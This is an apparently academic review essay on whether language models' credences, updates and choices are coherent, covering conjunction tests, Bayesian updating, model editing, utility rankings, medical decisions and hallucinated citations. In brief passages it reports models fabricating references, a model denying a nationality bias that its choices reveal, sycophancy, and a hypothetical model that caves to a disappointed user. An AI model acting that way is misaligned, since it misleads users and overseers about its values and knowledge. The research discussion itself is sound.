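The most famous coherence rule is that "A and B" cannot be more probable than A alone. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda who had been a politically active student. Most people rated her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. Many textbooks and articles repeat the example, so it probably appears many times in models' training data.

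Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested this conjunction rule and a less familiar one, that an outcome should not become less probable when the evidence for it gets stronger and nothing else changes. For example, a student's chance of passing an exam should not fall when her revision time rises from ten hours to fifteen. They gave models sequences of four such steps and counted how often the model's probability fell.

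| Model | Conjunction errors | Reversals between steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 3 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Mistral Large | 10% | 27.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 29.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 29.2% |

These figures are for English. Across ten languages, the reversal rate ranged from 26 to 47 per cent in the three models with full results, while conjunction errors stayed low. Mistral Large did worst on the conjunctions and best on the sequences, so success on one test is a poor predictor of success on the other.

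One possible reason is that a model has learned to recognise Linda-like questions without learning to keep probabilities in order generally. Cho and Koshiyama suggest instead that training corrects rules involving a single comparison more easily than rules that apply along a whole sequence. The conjunction test may also be easier to pass. "Rainy and cold" is often much less probable than "rainy", so an answer can be several points out without breaking the rule. Two neighbouring steps in a sequence may deserve almost the same probability, so a small error can put them in the wrong order. The published rates do not distinguish a fall from 71 to 70 from a fall from 71 to 40. The sequence test is also small, with 72 comparisons between steps, and the conjunction rates change only in increments of five points. These results are not enough to conclude that the models merely memorised the Linda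 problem.

Potash's results are better evidence that success doesn't transfer from one kind of question to another. When he asked for the probabilities of all the possible states of something, such as which of three faults a pump had, each model's answers typically added up to within two points of 100 per cent. The same models had trouble when they had to reason through a possibility that the question left open. On claims with several parts, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro tended to rate the whole claim too high relative to the parts, the same direction as the Linda error, while Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to rate it too low.

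### Conflicting beliefs or unstable answers?

A defender of the models could say that none of this reveals conflicting beliefs. Perhaps a model has a single stable credence, and its answers differ because of the random choice of tokens, the wording of the question or the role it is playing. (Disagreement among repeated answers can also be a sign of hallucination.)

Randomness is the easiest of these to rule out. In their main experiment, Cho and Koshiyama asked 16 models for the probability of success and of failure in 60 everyday scenarios, usually five or ten times each. Random errors should largely cancel out over so many answers, so the two probabilities should add up to about 100 on average. The average total was too high for 14 models, ranging from 104.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to 116.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. It was too low for Claude Opus 4.6 (94.9) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (92.3). The totals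 were correct when a scenario stated the probability, so the models could do the arithmetic.

Cho and Koshiyama mistakenly call a total above 100 optimism. An optimist who gives a start-up a 90 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of failure has a total of exactly 100. In their own opening example, a model gives 70 per cent for success and 15 per cent for failure, so it would count as a pessimist under their formula. Their results are good evidence of incoherence, but not of optimism.

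Wording is a more serious problem, particularly for the forecasting results. o1-mini failed the paraphrase check almost exactly as often as the negation check, so many of its apparent failures with negation may have been caused by the change in wording rather than by the negation itself.

Potash reworded his questions, which helps to distinguish unstable answers from conflicting beliefs. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were equally inconsistent on average, and their answers changed about equally with the wording. But GLM's inconsistencies mostly changed direction when the wording changed. Potash estimated that the inconsistency that persisted across wordings was equivalent to about 3 percentage points for a probability near 50 per cent, with zero inside the margin of error. For Gemini the estimate was about 7 points, with zero outside the margin. The margins are wide and overlap, but unstable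 answers explain GLM's inconsistency better than Gemini's. The most coherent models in the test, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, showed little inconsistency of either kind. There seem to be no published results for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

Sensitivity to wording doesn't fully excuse a model's conflicting answers. Someone who gives "the shop will close" a credence of 0.5 and "the shop will shut down" a credence of 0.6 has conflicting credences if she understands that the two sentences mean the same thing. If her answer changed with every rephrasing, we might instead say that she has only a vague credence, somewhere between 0.5 and 0.6, and that her exact figures make her opinion seem more definite than it is.

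Zhu and Griffiths gave the model the same general instructions for every question, as did Potash, so changes of role matter less here. Cho and Koshiyama also varied whether a scenario was about "a person", "you" or "a close friend", and the total changed by less than two points in the two models they tested this way. But if answers from separate conversations do not belong to one believer, even Gemini's lasting inconsistency is only a disagreement between instances of the model.

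### Updating on evidence

Coherence over time is harder to test, because the researcher has to know what a model believed before it received the evidence. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, used token probabilities. In one of their examples, a speaker is about to name a favourite author, and the model assigns probabilities to "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare". The evidence is a remark that the speaker prefers reading social observers. Bayes' theorem, the basis of conditionalisation, then requires:

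new odds = old odds × (probability of the remark if Austen / probability of the remark if Shakespeare)

If the old odds on Austen were 1 to 2, and the remark is four times as probable coming from an Austen reader, the new odds should be 2 to 1. Imran and colleagues took all these probabilities from the model, so they were testing its consistency, not its knowledge of literature.

They tested models from five families, from small versions of GPT-2 to Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters. The models updated in the right direction about 64 to 76 per cent of the time. The correlation between the required and actual updates rose with model size, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for the largest Qwen model. But every model updated too little. The largest Qwen model moved slightly less than half as far as it should have on a logarithmic scale, which in the example would take the odds on Austen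 only to about even. The correlation does not measure this shortfall, since a model that always moved a tenth of the required distance would have a correlation of 1.

All these models were pure text predictors without fine-tuning. By the standard of Hofweber and colleagues, they had no beliefs to update and were only predicting what some unnamed speaker would say next. *BASIL* (2025) studies sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, by asking a model to state its probabilities and making a similar comparison with Bayes' rule.

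Another test relies on the fact that a coherent person cannot expect to change her mind in a particular direction. Before Nora opens the curtains, she thinks there is a 0.4 chance of dark clouds, which would raise her credence in rain to 0.75, and a 0.6 chance of no dark clouds, which would lower it to 0.1. Her credence now should be the weighted average, 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36. If she expected to end up more confident than that, she should be more confident already. Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected future value equals its current value.

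In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's starting belief predicts how its belief changes as it reasons in writing. They had six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, reason about future events, contested opinions from an online debating forum, and whether a conference would accept a paper. Another model estimated the belief expressed at each step. The score is the slope of a line that predicts the change from the starting belief, and it should be zero for a rational reasoner. It was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions in which a single model reasoned alone. The average was 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for contested opinions. With a score of 0.1, a claim that starts at 0.8 gains 0.04 more at each step, on average, than one that starts at 0.4. Higher scores also went with less accurate forecasts.

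He and colleagues call this entrenchment. Random errors by the judging model do not explain it, because they would push the score down. If the judge accidentally rates a starting belief too high, the belief will appear to fall afterwards. But an observer can sometimes predict a change that the reasoner should not have expected. If a forecaster's first estimates are all too close to 0.5, they will tend to move towards 0 or 1 as she learns more, even if she updates them perfectly by Bayes' theorem. Her fault is poor calibration, which is a matter of substantive rationality. Zhu and Griffiths found the same pull towards the middle in earlier models, so some of what He and colleagues measured may come from overly cautious first answers rather than stubborn reasoning.

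In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested coherence without relying on a judge or on facts about the outside world. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in one conversation and read its token probabilities each time. A model's own earlier guesses are not new evidence about the question, so the probabilities should stay the same on average. They drifted for roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the conversation with five answers that the model had given independently removed most of the drift, and training also reduced it. The settling is encouraging but does not prove coherence, because the average can stay constant while individual runs still change in predictable ways. In the games studied in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, by contrast, the models' updates moved further from what Bayes' theorem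 requires as interactions got longer.

### What follows when one fact changes

If a football fan learns that a player has moved from Madrid to Manchester, she will change her belief about which league he plays in but not about his nationality. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) draws the same distinction for model editing, which alters a model's parameters to change one fact without retraining the model. An edit should spread to whatever depends on the fact and leave everything else unchanged.

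Editing one fact in a language model often fails to change the model's answers about related facts. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 edits about well-known people and things on RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests for these related changes. With three editing methods, the edited model was right about what followed logically from the new fact only 19 to 26 per cent of the time. All three methods scored zero on one kind of two-step inference. Two of them scored perfectly on a test of whether other facts were preserved, so the usual problem was that too little changed.

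Hase and colleagues, in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), question whether such tests measure rational belief revision. Earlier researchers had borrowed that concept from philosophy and concluded that an edited model should remain logically consistent. But many edits have consequences that nobody knows. Suppose someone edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It could have been moved there, or Gustave Eiffel could have built it there, and these imply different things about Paris. As with Mia and the empty car park, logic does not determine which other beliefs should go. Researchers have also used many claims that are too vague to have definite consequences, such as "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck". Hase and colleagues propose testing edits in a partly artificial setting that allows more exact standards. They also list as an open problem whether models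 have editable beliefs at all.

The low scores probably reflect the editing methods more than the rationality of models. If a surgeon implanted a single belief in a patient's brain, the patient's other beliefs would not fit it at first either, and we would not blame her for that. It would be fairer to ask whether she would resolve the conflict once she noticed it.

### The reversal curse

Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on "A is B" often failed to learn "B is A", a related weakness they called the reversal curse. In 2023, this seemed to be a basic limit of language models. For example, a model could read that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space and still be unable to name the first woman in space. Strictly, this is a failure of closure, because the model does not draw a conclusion that follows from what it has learned. It contradicts itself only if it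 names somebody else.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two terms in a statement does not always give a valid inference. For example, "Tereshkova was a cosmonaut" does not imply that any given cosmonaut was Tereshkova. A fair test of reversal needs an inverse relation, such as "is the child of" for "is the parent of". A model that reversed every statement would make a different mistake, because it would draw invalid inferences.

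Developers can now largely train the problem away, for example by hiding words anywhere in a sentence and having the model fill them in. But Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that this works only if the training makes the model predict the first term, A, as well as B. Inside small models trained this way, they found little sign of a single fact that the model could read in either direction. The evidence better fitted two separate entries, one for each direction. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same is true of the strongest models of late 2026. If so, their answers in the two directions agree because they learned each direction separately, and editing one entry could leave the other unchanged.

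## How coherent are models' choices, and do they fit the models' stated beliefs?

A person can have coherent beliefs about the weather and still make purchases that no utility function explains. The same could be true of a language model, so researchers test models' choices as well as their probabilities. The first tests used the budget problems that economists give to people, and the models did very well.

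### Spending on a budget

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave GPT-3.5 problems like Dana's choice between apples and pears. In each problem, the model divided 100 points between two goods at stated prices. The pair of goods was two risky securities, money now and money in a month, money for oneself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers gave the choices in each set of 25 problems a single score on the critical cost efficiency index, where perfectly consistent choices score 1.

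GPT-3.5 averaged between 0.997 and 0.999 on the four kinds of problem, while people in a representative US sample averaged between 0.963 and 0.985. The test was hard to pass by luck, since 99.9 per cent of simulated shoppers who chose at random violated GARP. But a shopper who followed a simple rule, always spending half the budget on each good, would be perfectly consistent. GPT-3.5 responded to prices more than this rule does. The preferences that Chen and colleagues fitted to its food choices imply that, when tomatoes cost half as much as meat, it bought nearly four times as much tomato as meat.

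This consistency depended on how the choices were presented. When Chen and colleagues described the same budgets with prices written as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units", the average score fell to 0.698 for money shared with a stranger and to about 0.9 for the other goods. When they offered eleven fixed options instead of a free choice of amounts, the averages fell to between 0.780 and 0.908. People's scores also fell, but by less. Chen and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar wording may have pushed the model towards common phrases such as "50-50 split". That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that always split its points evenly would have scored 1.

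Andrews points out that these tests used only two goods and relatively few budgets, and he thinks richer problems would be harder. He also cites a 2025 study by Wen in which giving a model a specialist role, such as biotechnology expert, made its purchases much less consistent. Chen and colleagues had varied only the imaginary shopper's age, sex, education and ethnicity, and these changes made no difference to GPT-3.5's scores.

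### Ranking states of the world

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed pairs of these to 23 models and asked which state each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability of choosing one state over the other.

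To see whether a utility function could explain the choices, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows the model's valuation to fluctuate:

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1 and y an average of 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues estimated the utilities from some comparisons and used them to predict others. The predictions were more accurate for larger models.

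Cycles were also rare in larger models. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, but in the largest models fewer than 1 per cent of groups formed one. Even if next-word predictors are bound to have cyclical preferences somewhere, as Goldstein argued, these are uncommon in the larger models.

Larger models also came closer to maximising expected utility. The utility they assigned to a lottery was closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. This was true even when they had to work out the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility they assigned to a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the weighted average of the utilities they assigned to particular Democratic candidates winning.

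Some of the values were alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up roughly ten American lives to save one Japanese life. Like Jo's plan with the cleaver, such preferences can be perfectly coherent and still be terrible. Andrews warns developers not to treat coherence as a sign of good values.

A utility function that fits a model's choices among a fixed list of outcomes may also reveal little about what the model would choose if one of those outcomes changed slightly. If the model values an outcome for some feature, it should prefer a version with more of that feature.

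### Making one option better

In June 2026, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar tested this in *Incoherent Values?*. They turned each outcome they took from the earlier study into a "ladder" of seven versions, with the original in the middle. A ladder about a medical treatment, for instance, might run from barely relieving pain to curing the disease. They compared every step of 100 ladders with the same 30 unrelated statements, asking about each pair 20 times, half the time in reverse order.

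For each ladder and comparison statement, this gives seven win rates, the proportions of trials in which the model chose the ladder's version. A coherent model's win rates should never fall as the version improves:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

A model's monotonicity score is the percentage of its 3,000 curves that meet this condition. The table gives the scores of six models with reasoning mode off and on. It also gives the percentage of curves in which a statistical test found a clear trend along the ladder.

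| Model | Score, off | Score, on | Clear trend, off | Clear trend, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Even the best model broke the rule on a fifth of its curves. Larger models did not reliably do better. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the standard version in both modes, and the small Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0 per cent, slightly more than the standard GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues wonder whether distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs, makes preferences more coherent. This is a guess, because they tested only one model family at several sizes.

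The score is very strict. A curve fails if a single win rate falls from 0.50 to 0.45, a difference of one answer in 20. It also fails if a win rate falls from 0.90 to 0.80, although the model still usually prefers both versions to the comparison statement. Many of the failures may be much milder than a cycle, in which the model would prefer the worse version to the statement, the statement to the better version, and the better version to the worse one. GLM-4.5's base model, a text predictor without fine-tuning, scored only 10.1 per cent even though its curves were very close to ones that never change direction. Ajayi and colleagues read this model's preferences from its token probabilities, which show even tiny dips.

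Chance can also cause reversals in a curve. Suppose a model's underlying win rates are 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90. If we drew 20 independent answers at each step, the observed rates would contain at least one reversal about six times in ten. Chance probably had less effect in the actual experiment, because Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and found that most win rates were close to 0 or 1.

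Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders and GPT-5.5 checked their order. When the tested models chose between two versions from the same ladder, they agreed with the intended order 97.3 per cent of the time on average, so the reversals conflict with the models' own direct comparisons and not just with the intended order. Opus 4.6 may still have had an advantage on ladders it wrote itself.

The score is also too generous in one respect. A model that always chose the comparison statement would have seven win rates of 0 and pass every time, even if it didn't care about the difference between the versions. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but it also had unusually flat curves and the smallest share of curves with a clear trend. Reasoning reduced that share in all six models in the table. Part of the benefit of reasoning may therefore come from more one-sided choices, so Nano's 33-point gain probably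 overstates how much more coherent it became.

A reversal may also reflect a missing preference rather than a conflict between preferences. Iris had no preference between her Fabergé egg and her wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg did not change that. If forced to choose twice, she might pick the egg first and the album second, even if the egg had become slightly more valuable in between. The models, too, could not answer that they had no preference. On this reading, they violate completeness, which is much less clearly a fault than having cyclic preferences.

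Ajayi and colleagues found the lowest scores on religion and personal freedom, and the highest on life and species. They suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text, but disagreement about religion may also leave a model with no settled preference. The evidence is thin, since only one of the 100 ladders was about religion and only three were about personal freedom.

### The axioms of expected utility

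*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, January 2026) directly tested whether models satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Models of different families and sizes satisfied the axioms more often with reasoning mode on. Tak and colleagues conclude that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements of rationality, and that economists should not use them to simulate decision-makers.

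Some of the tests gave the model a clear goal, while others left the goal open and checked only whether its preferences were coherent. The overall compliance score covers both kinds. A model that picks the option with the highest expected profit when told to maximise profit is following instructions and doing arithmetic. Only the open-ended tests can show whether the model has coherent preferences of its own. Reasoning could raise the overall score by improving results on either kind of test.

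One small model, Qwen3 4B, does seem to have a stable default. With reasoning on, it usually chose whichever option was worth more on average, even without instructions to do so. By that standard, a 10 per cent chance of $100, worth $10 on average, beats a certain $5. When Tak and colleagues prompted the model to feel fear, it almost never gambled. Its compliance with the axioms fell only modestly under such prompts, so its choices became more cautious but not much less coherent.

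The same model strongly preferred a bet with a known 50 per cent chance of winning to a bet with an unknown chance and the same prize. This does not violate the four axioms, which concern only known probabilities. It may also be consistent with expected utility, since the model may have expected the unknown chance to be below 50 per cent. To find a conflict, we would have to reverse the unknown bet so that it paid out exactly when the original would lose. If the model still preferred the known bet, no coherent credences could explain both choices, because its credences in an event and in the event's negation would both have to be below 0.5 and so could not sum to 1.

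### Ranking moral wrongs

Choices between moral wrongs are a harder test, since there is no obvious quantity such as money to maximise. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether models' moral choices fit any ranking. It used six sets of short descriptions of wrongdoing, graded by severity. Each set had seven descriptions, one for each principle breached: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A model saw two descriptions at a time and chose the morally worse one, so it made 21 choices to cover every pair in a set. Five models went through each set in two orders of presentation, which produced 60 sets of choices.

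Wasson and colleagues read the probability of each answer from the model's first token. They counted a set as fitting a single ranking if the model gave the higher-ranked wrong in every pair a probability of at least 50 per cent, and as fitting decisively if that probability was always at least 90 per cent. Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted a single ranking and only 8 did so decisively. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting a ranking and 6 fitting decisively. DeepSeek V3.2 had 9 sets that fitted a ranking, but none that fitted decisively. The other models were Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast.

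A result of 36 out of 60 is far better than chance, though Wasson and colleagues present it as a failure. A model choosing at random in each of the 21 pairs would produce a perfect ranking in only about one set in 400.

The order of presentation is a bigger problem. In 26 of 30 cases, swapping the two descriptions changed the ranking or where it broke down. In one set, Grok ranked a breach of physical care as the worst of the seven wrongs, but as the second least bad after the swap. A model that favoured whichever description came first could produce a perfect ranking if the descriptions always appeared in the same order, and the opposite ranking if they were swapped. So transitive choices within one order are weak evidence that a model is weighing the wrongs against each other.

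Wasson and colleagues also tested whether each set of probabilities could come from a fixed mixture of rankings, with the model spreading its probability over several rankings as in Goldstein's argument. Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. So if a model's choices come from a mixture, and it chooses A over B 90 per cent of the time and B over C 90 per cent of the time, it must choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. If it does so only 60 per cent of the time, its choices fit a single ranking but no mixture. Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted a mixture. At least for these models, answers to different questions usually do not reflect the single underlying mixture of rankings that Goldstein's semantic premise requires of an ideal model.

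When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a clear ranking with physical care first and loyalty last, which is also how most people rank them. But these averaged rankings matched none of the models' individual rankings. A strong ranking in some sets can outweigh cycles in others, so averaging can create an order the model never followed.

Mazeika and colleagues also averaged, which may partly explain their low rate of cycles. Their averaging is easier to defend because they combined the two orderings of the same pair, which cancels any preference for the first option. Wasson and colleagues also averaged across different descriptions, and a model might reasonably rank a minor betrayal differently from a serious one. All five models in the moral study ran without reasoning, so it is unknown whether reasoning would make their rankings more stable.

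### Acting on stated probabilities

A model's choices can be coherent without reflecting the probabilities it states. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, examined this in medical diagnosis. They gave models a patient's details and asked how likely the patient was to have a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they gave the same details and asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. The cases involved heart disease, diabetes, and fever or crying in children. The models were GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

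Yamin and colleagues tested two conditions that should hold regardless of how heavily the model weighs each type of mistake. One is that the stated probability should contain all the model's information about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses the disease in 20 patients and rules it out in 80. If 12 of the 20 have the disease but only 18 of the 80 do, the diagnoses contain information that was missing from the stated probability. An observer who used both could predict who is ill with about 11 per cent less squared error than by using the probability alone.

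All 16 combinations of model and task violated this condition, mostly by small amounts. Adding the model's decision reduced prediction error by an average of 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout and 5 or 6 per cent for the other models. In four combinations, it did not reduce the error.

Yamin and colleagues describe an agent that fails this test as knowing more than it says, but a model might also fail because it reports its belief imprecisely. For example, it might report credences of 0.26 and 0.34 both as 30 per cent, while its decisions still depend on the difference. Smolin and Wilder allow for this by treating a stated probability as one noisy measurement of an underlying belief, and they found that this belief predicted the choices of capable models well. So failing the test shows that a model's stated probabilities don't fully report what it believes, but a single belief could still underlie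 both the stated probability and the decision.

The other condition is that as a model's stated probability of illness rises, its decisions should shift towards the options that are better if the patient is ill. For each model and task, Yamin and colleagues looked for an assignment of values under which the decisions met this condition. They found clear support in nine of the 16 combinations and a clear violation in one, Llama 4 Scout's decisions about fever. The other six were compatible with the condition but did not establish it.

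These conditions leave a lot of room, because they allow a model to have almost any attitude to mistakes. Smolin and Wilder's September 2026 experiment was more demanding, since they told the model how much each mistake would cost. Suppose missing a case of kidney disease is nine times as bad as ordering a needless test. If p is the probability of disease, ordering the test is better when

9p > 1 − p

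which is true when p is above 10 per cent. They also presented the same problem in two other ways, by telling the model to act above 10 per cent and by offering a bet that won nine points or lost one. A model that simply maximises expected points should act at the same probability in all three versions.

GPT-5.6 Terra began to act at close to the correct probability, and the wording of the choice made little difference. Qwen3 32B was less accurate, and Gemma 3 4B was the least accurate of the three. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the choice was described as a bet. Smolin and Wilder note that this could be risk aversion, which is not irrational. But a model's willingness to risk the same points should not depend on whether the choice is called a bet.

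*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of? (2025)* found similar evidence in models' decisions about whether to accept contracts that would pay off only if the model succeeded at a task. The decisions were approximately rational given the chances of success that the models reported. A model that overrates its abilities has a substantive fault, but it can still pass this test, because accepting a bad contract fits its belief that it will succeed.

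GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna are the most recent models in any of these experiments. There seem to be no published results for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

### Is this weakness of will?

A weak-willed, or akratic, smoker sincerely says she should not have another cigarette and then lights one. Models sometimes show a similar gap between what they endorse and what they choose. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked outright, although its choices imply large differences. Wasson and colleagues cite research in which models' stated values did not predict their later judgements. Arka Pal and colleagues found in 2025 that models' bets did not always match their stated confidence.

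The comparison with the smoker is imperfect. She has one judgement about one cigarette and a craving that conflicts with it. GPT-4o's denial is a general statement, and its implied exchange rate comes from many choices about different numbers of lives. It may never have judged that it ought to choose differently in any of those cases. A closer match is a person who says she treats everyone equally but favours men when hiring. She may be a hypocrite, or she may not know her own preferences, but she need not be weak-willed.

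Some gaps have simpler explanations than akrasia. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest estimated utility just over 60 per cent of the time. If two paintings have almost the same utility, naming the lower-ranked one is hardly akratic. Random token sampling can account for other cases.

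Separate conversations also make it hard to call a model akratic. Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability and the diagnosis in separate conversations so that one answer would not influence the other. This is good experimental practice, but if each conversation involves a different agent with its own beliefs, even a large mismatch between the answers is only a disagreement between two agents.

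In a better test of weakness of will, researchers would ask a model, in a single conversation, what it ought to do all things considered, and then give it the chance to act on that judgment. They would repeat this many times to rule out random slips and look for a pattern in the cases where the model acted against its judgment. If a model regularly judged that it should refuse a request and then complied whenever the user seemed disappointed, its tendency to please would play a similar role to the smoker's craving. Attributing weakness of will to the model would then help predict what it does, which is the standard that interpretationists use.

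### Testing beliefs and values together

None of these experiments shows whether one set of beliefs and one utility function could explain all of a model's choices under uncertainty. Mazeika and colleagues tested how models value lotteries, and Yamin and colleagues tested whether decisions follow stated probabilities. Echenique and Saito's test, which Leo failed with his rain tickets, would test both together. Andrews reviewed the evidence in August 2026 and wrote that such tests on language models "appear not to exist".

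Such a test would be easy to run. A researcher would give a model a budget for tickets like Leo's, then change the prices and repeat the question many times. She could also ask the model for its probability of rain and compare that with its purchases. Suppose its stated probability is 70 per cent, but it buys more dry tickets than rain tickets when rain tickets cost £0.40 and dry ones £0.60. The purchase conflicts with the stated probability under any risk-averse utility function, because a risk-averse buyer would choose it only if the chance of rain were 40 per cent or less.

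Chen and colleagues' choice problems with two risky securities come closest to this. Each security had an even chance of paying out, so an expected-utility maximiser should give the better outcome a weight of 0.5. The weight that best fitted GPT-3.5's choices was 0.508, compared with 0.618 for people. However, Chen and colleagues fixed the chances in advance, so the model did not have to form a belief about them. They also assumed a particular type of utility function instead of testing whether any utility function could fit the choices.

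A failure on the full test would also need careful interpretation, because a model that dislikes unknown odds as much as Qwen3 did could fail it. Also running the weaker tests that allow for such caution would help distinguish a cautious model from one whose choices have no consistent basis.

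## Is hallucination a failure of rationality?

Suppose a nurse asks a language model for research on naps during night shifts, and the model cites "Pickard and Lowe (2014), *Napping and Recall in Night-Shift Nurses*". No such article exists. The citation is a hallucination, a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

Such references often get into print. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025. Maxim Topaz, who develops AI for healthcare at Columbia University, told Fortune (2026) that an AI tool had put an invented source into his work. He and his colleagues then found more than 4,000 fabricated references in nearly 3,000 biomedical papers.

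### Four explanations of one false citation

In a 2024 blog post, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the Oxford machine-learning group OATML complains that people now use "hallucination" for almost every kind of error. A model can produce the same false citation in different ways, not all of them irrational.

| Why the model cites Pickard and Lowe | Kind of failure |
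|---|---|
| Its training text included several papers that cite them | None: an honest error |
| Nothing in its training text or context supports the citation | Substantive |
| It believes that the article exists, but also that Lowe never published anything | Structural |
| It has a credence of only 0.2 that the article exists, but cites it without warning | Structural, if it aims to tell the truth |

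In an honest error, the model responds correctly to misleading evidence, as Lois did when she decided to eat the contaminated fish. Such errors may become more common as future models learn from papers with invented references.

A claim without support is a substantive failure even if it turns out to be true. If a Pickard and a Lowe did write that article together, the model was right by luck. Some theorists go further and define hallucination entirely by lack of support. *Innovation* (2026) describes a mathematical framework that counts a statement as a fact only if it belongs to the body of documents from which the training text comes. A model trained on Wikipedia would then hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, including a correct proof of a new theorem.

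The last case in the table is incoherent only if the speaker intends to tell the truth. A con man who cites an article he doubts exists is dishonest, but his attitudes do not conflict, because he never had that intention. A librarian who intends to give only real references, and knowingly gives a doubtful one, is incoherent in much the same way as the shopper who does not get on her bike. The librarian could avoid the conflict by adding "I'm not sure this exists".

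A model can also hallucinate while being perfectly coherent. Suppose it gives the same authors, year and journal for the article in every conversation, assigns a 95 per cent chance that the article exists and a 5 per cent chance that it doesn't, and would bet at those odds. Its beliefs and choices fit together, but nothing supports them. *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, by shubhamg, reports something similar from a small experiment with Claude Opus 4.8 in July 2026. When a user correctly recalled an episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld*, the model confidently told him he was wrong, attributed the story to a different character and invented a girlfriend called Gwen.

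A model can also be incoherent without hallucinating. Suppose the nurse asks whether a real article exists, and the model gives a 60 per cent chance that it does and, in the next sentence, a 60 per cent chance that it does not. The model's credences are incoherent, but it has not asserted anything false about the article. Factual accuracy and coherence therefore need separate checks.

### Why predicting text leads to false statements

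*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pre-training would lead models to produce false statements even if the training text contained no errors. It compares generating a statement with the seemingly easier task of classifying one as valid or invalid, when half of the examples are valid statements from the training text and half are random errors.

Any language model can do the classifying. We count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

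share of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × share of examples misclassified − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their actual share of the training text.

For example, suppose all the statements are about one person's birthday, so that one date is valid and 364 are errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies every date as an error. It is wrong about the valid date, which makes up half of the examples. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0, and

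share of errors ≥ 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 0.997

A model that cannot recognise the right date cannot reliably generate it. When the model generates a date, it will be wrong 364 times in 365, or about 99.7% of the time.

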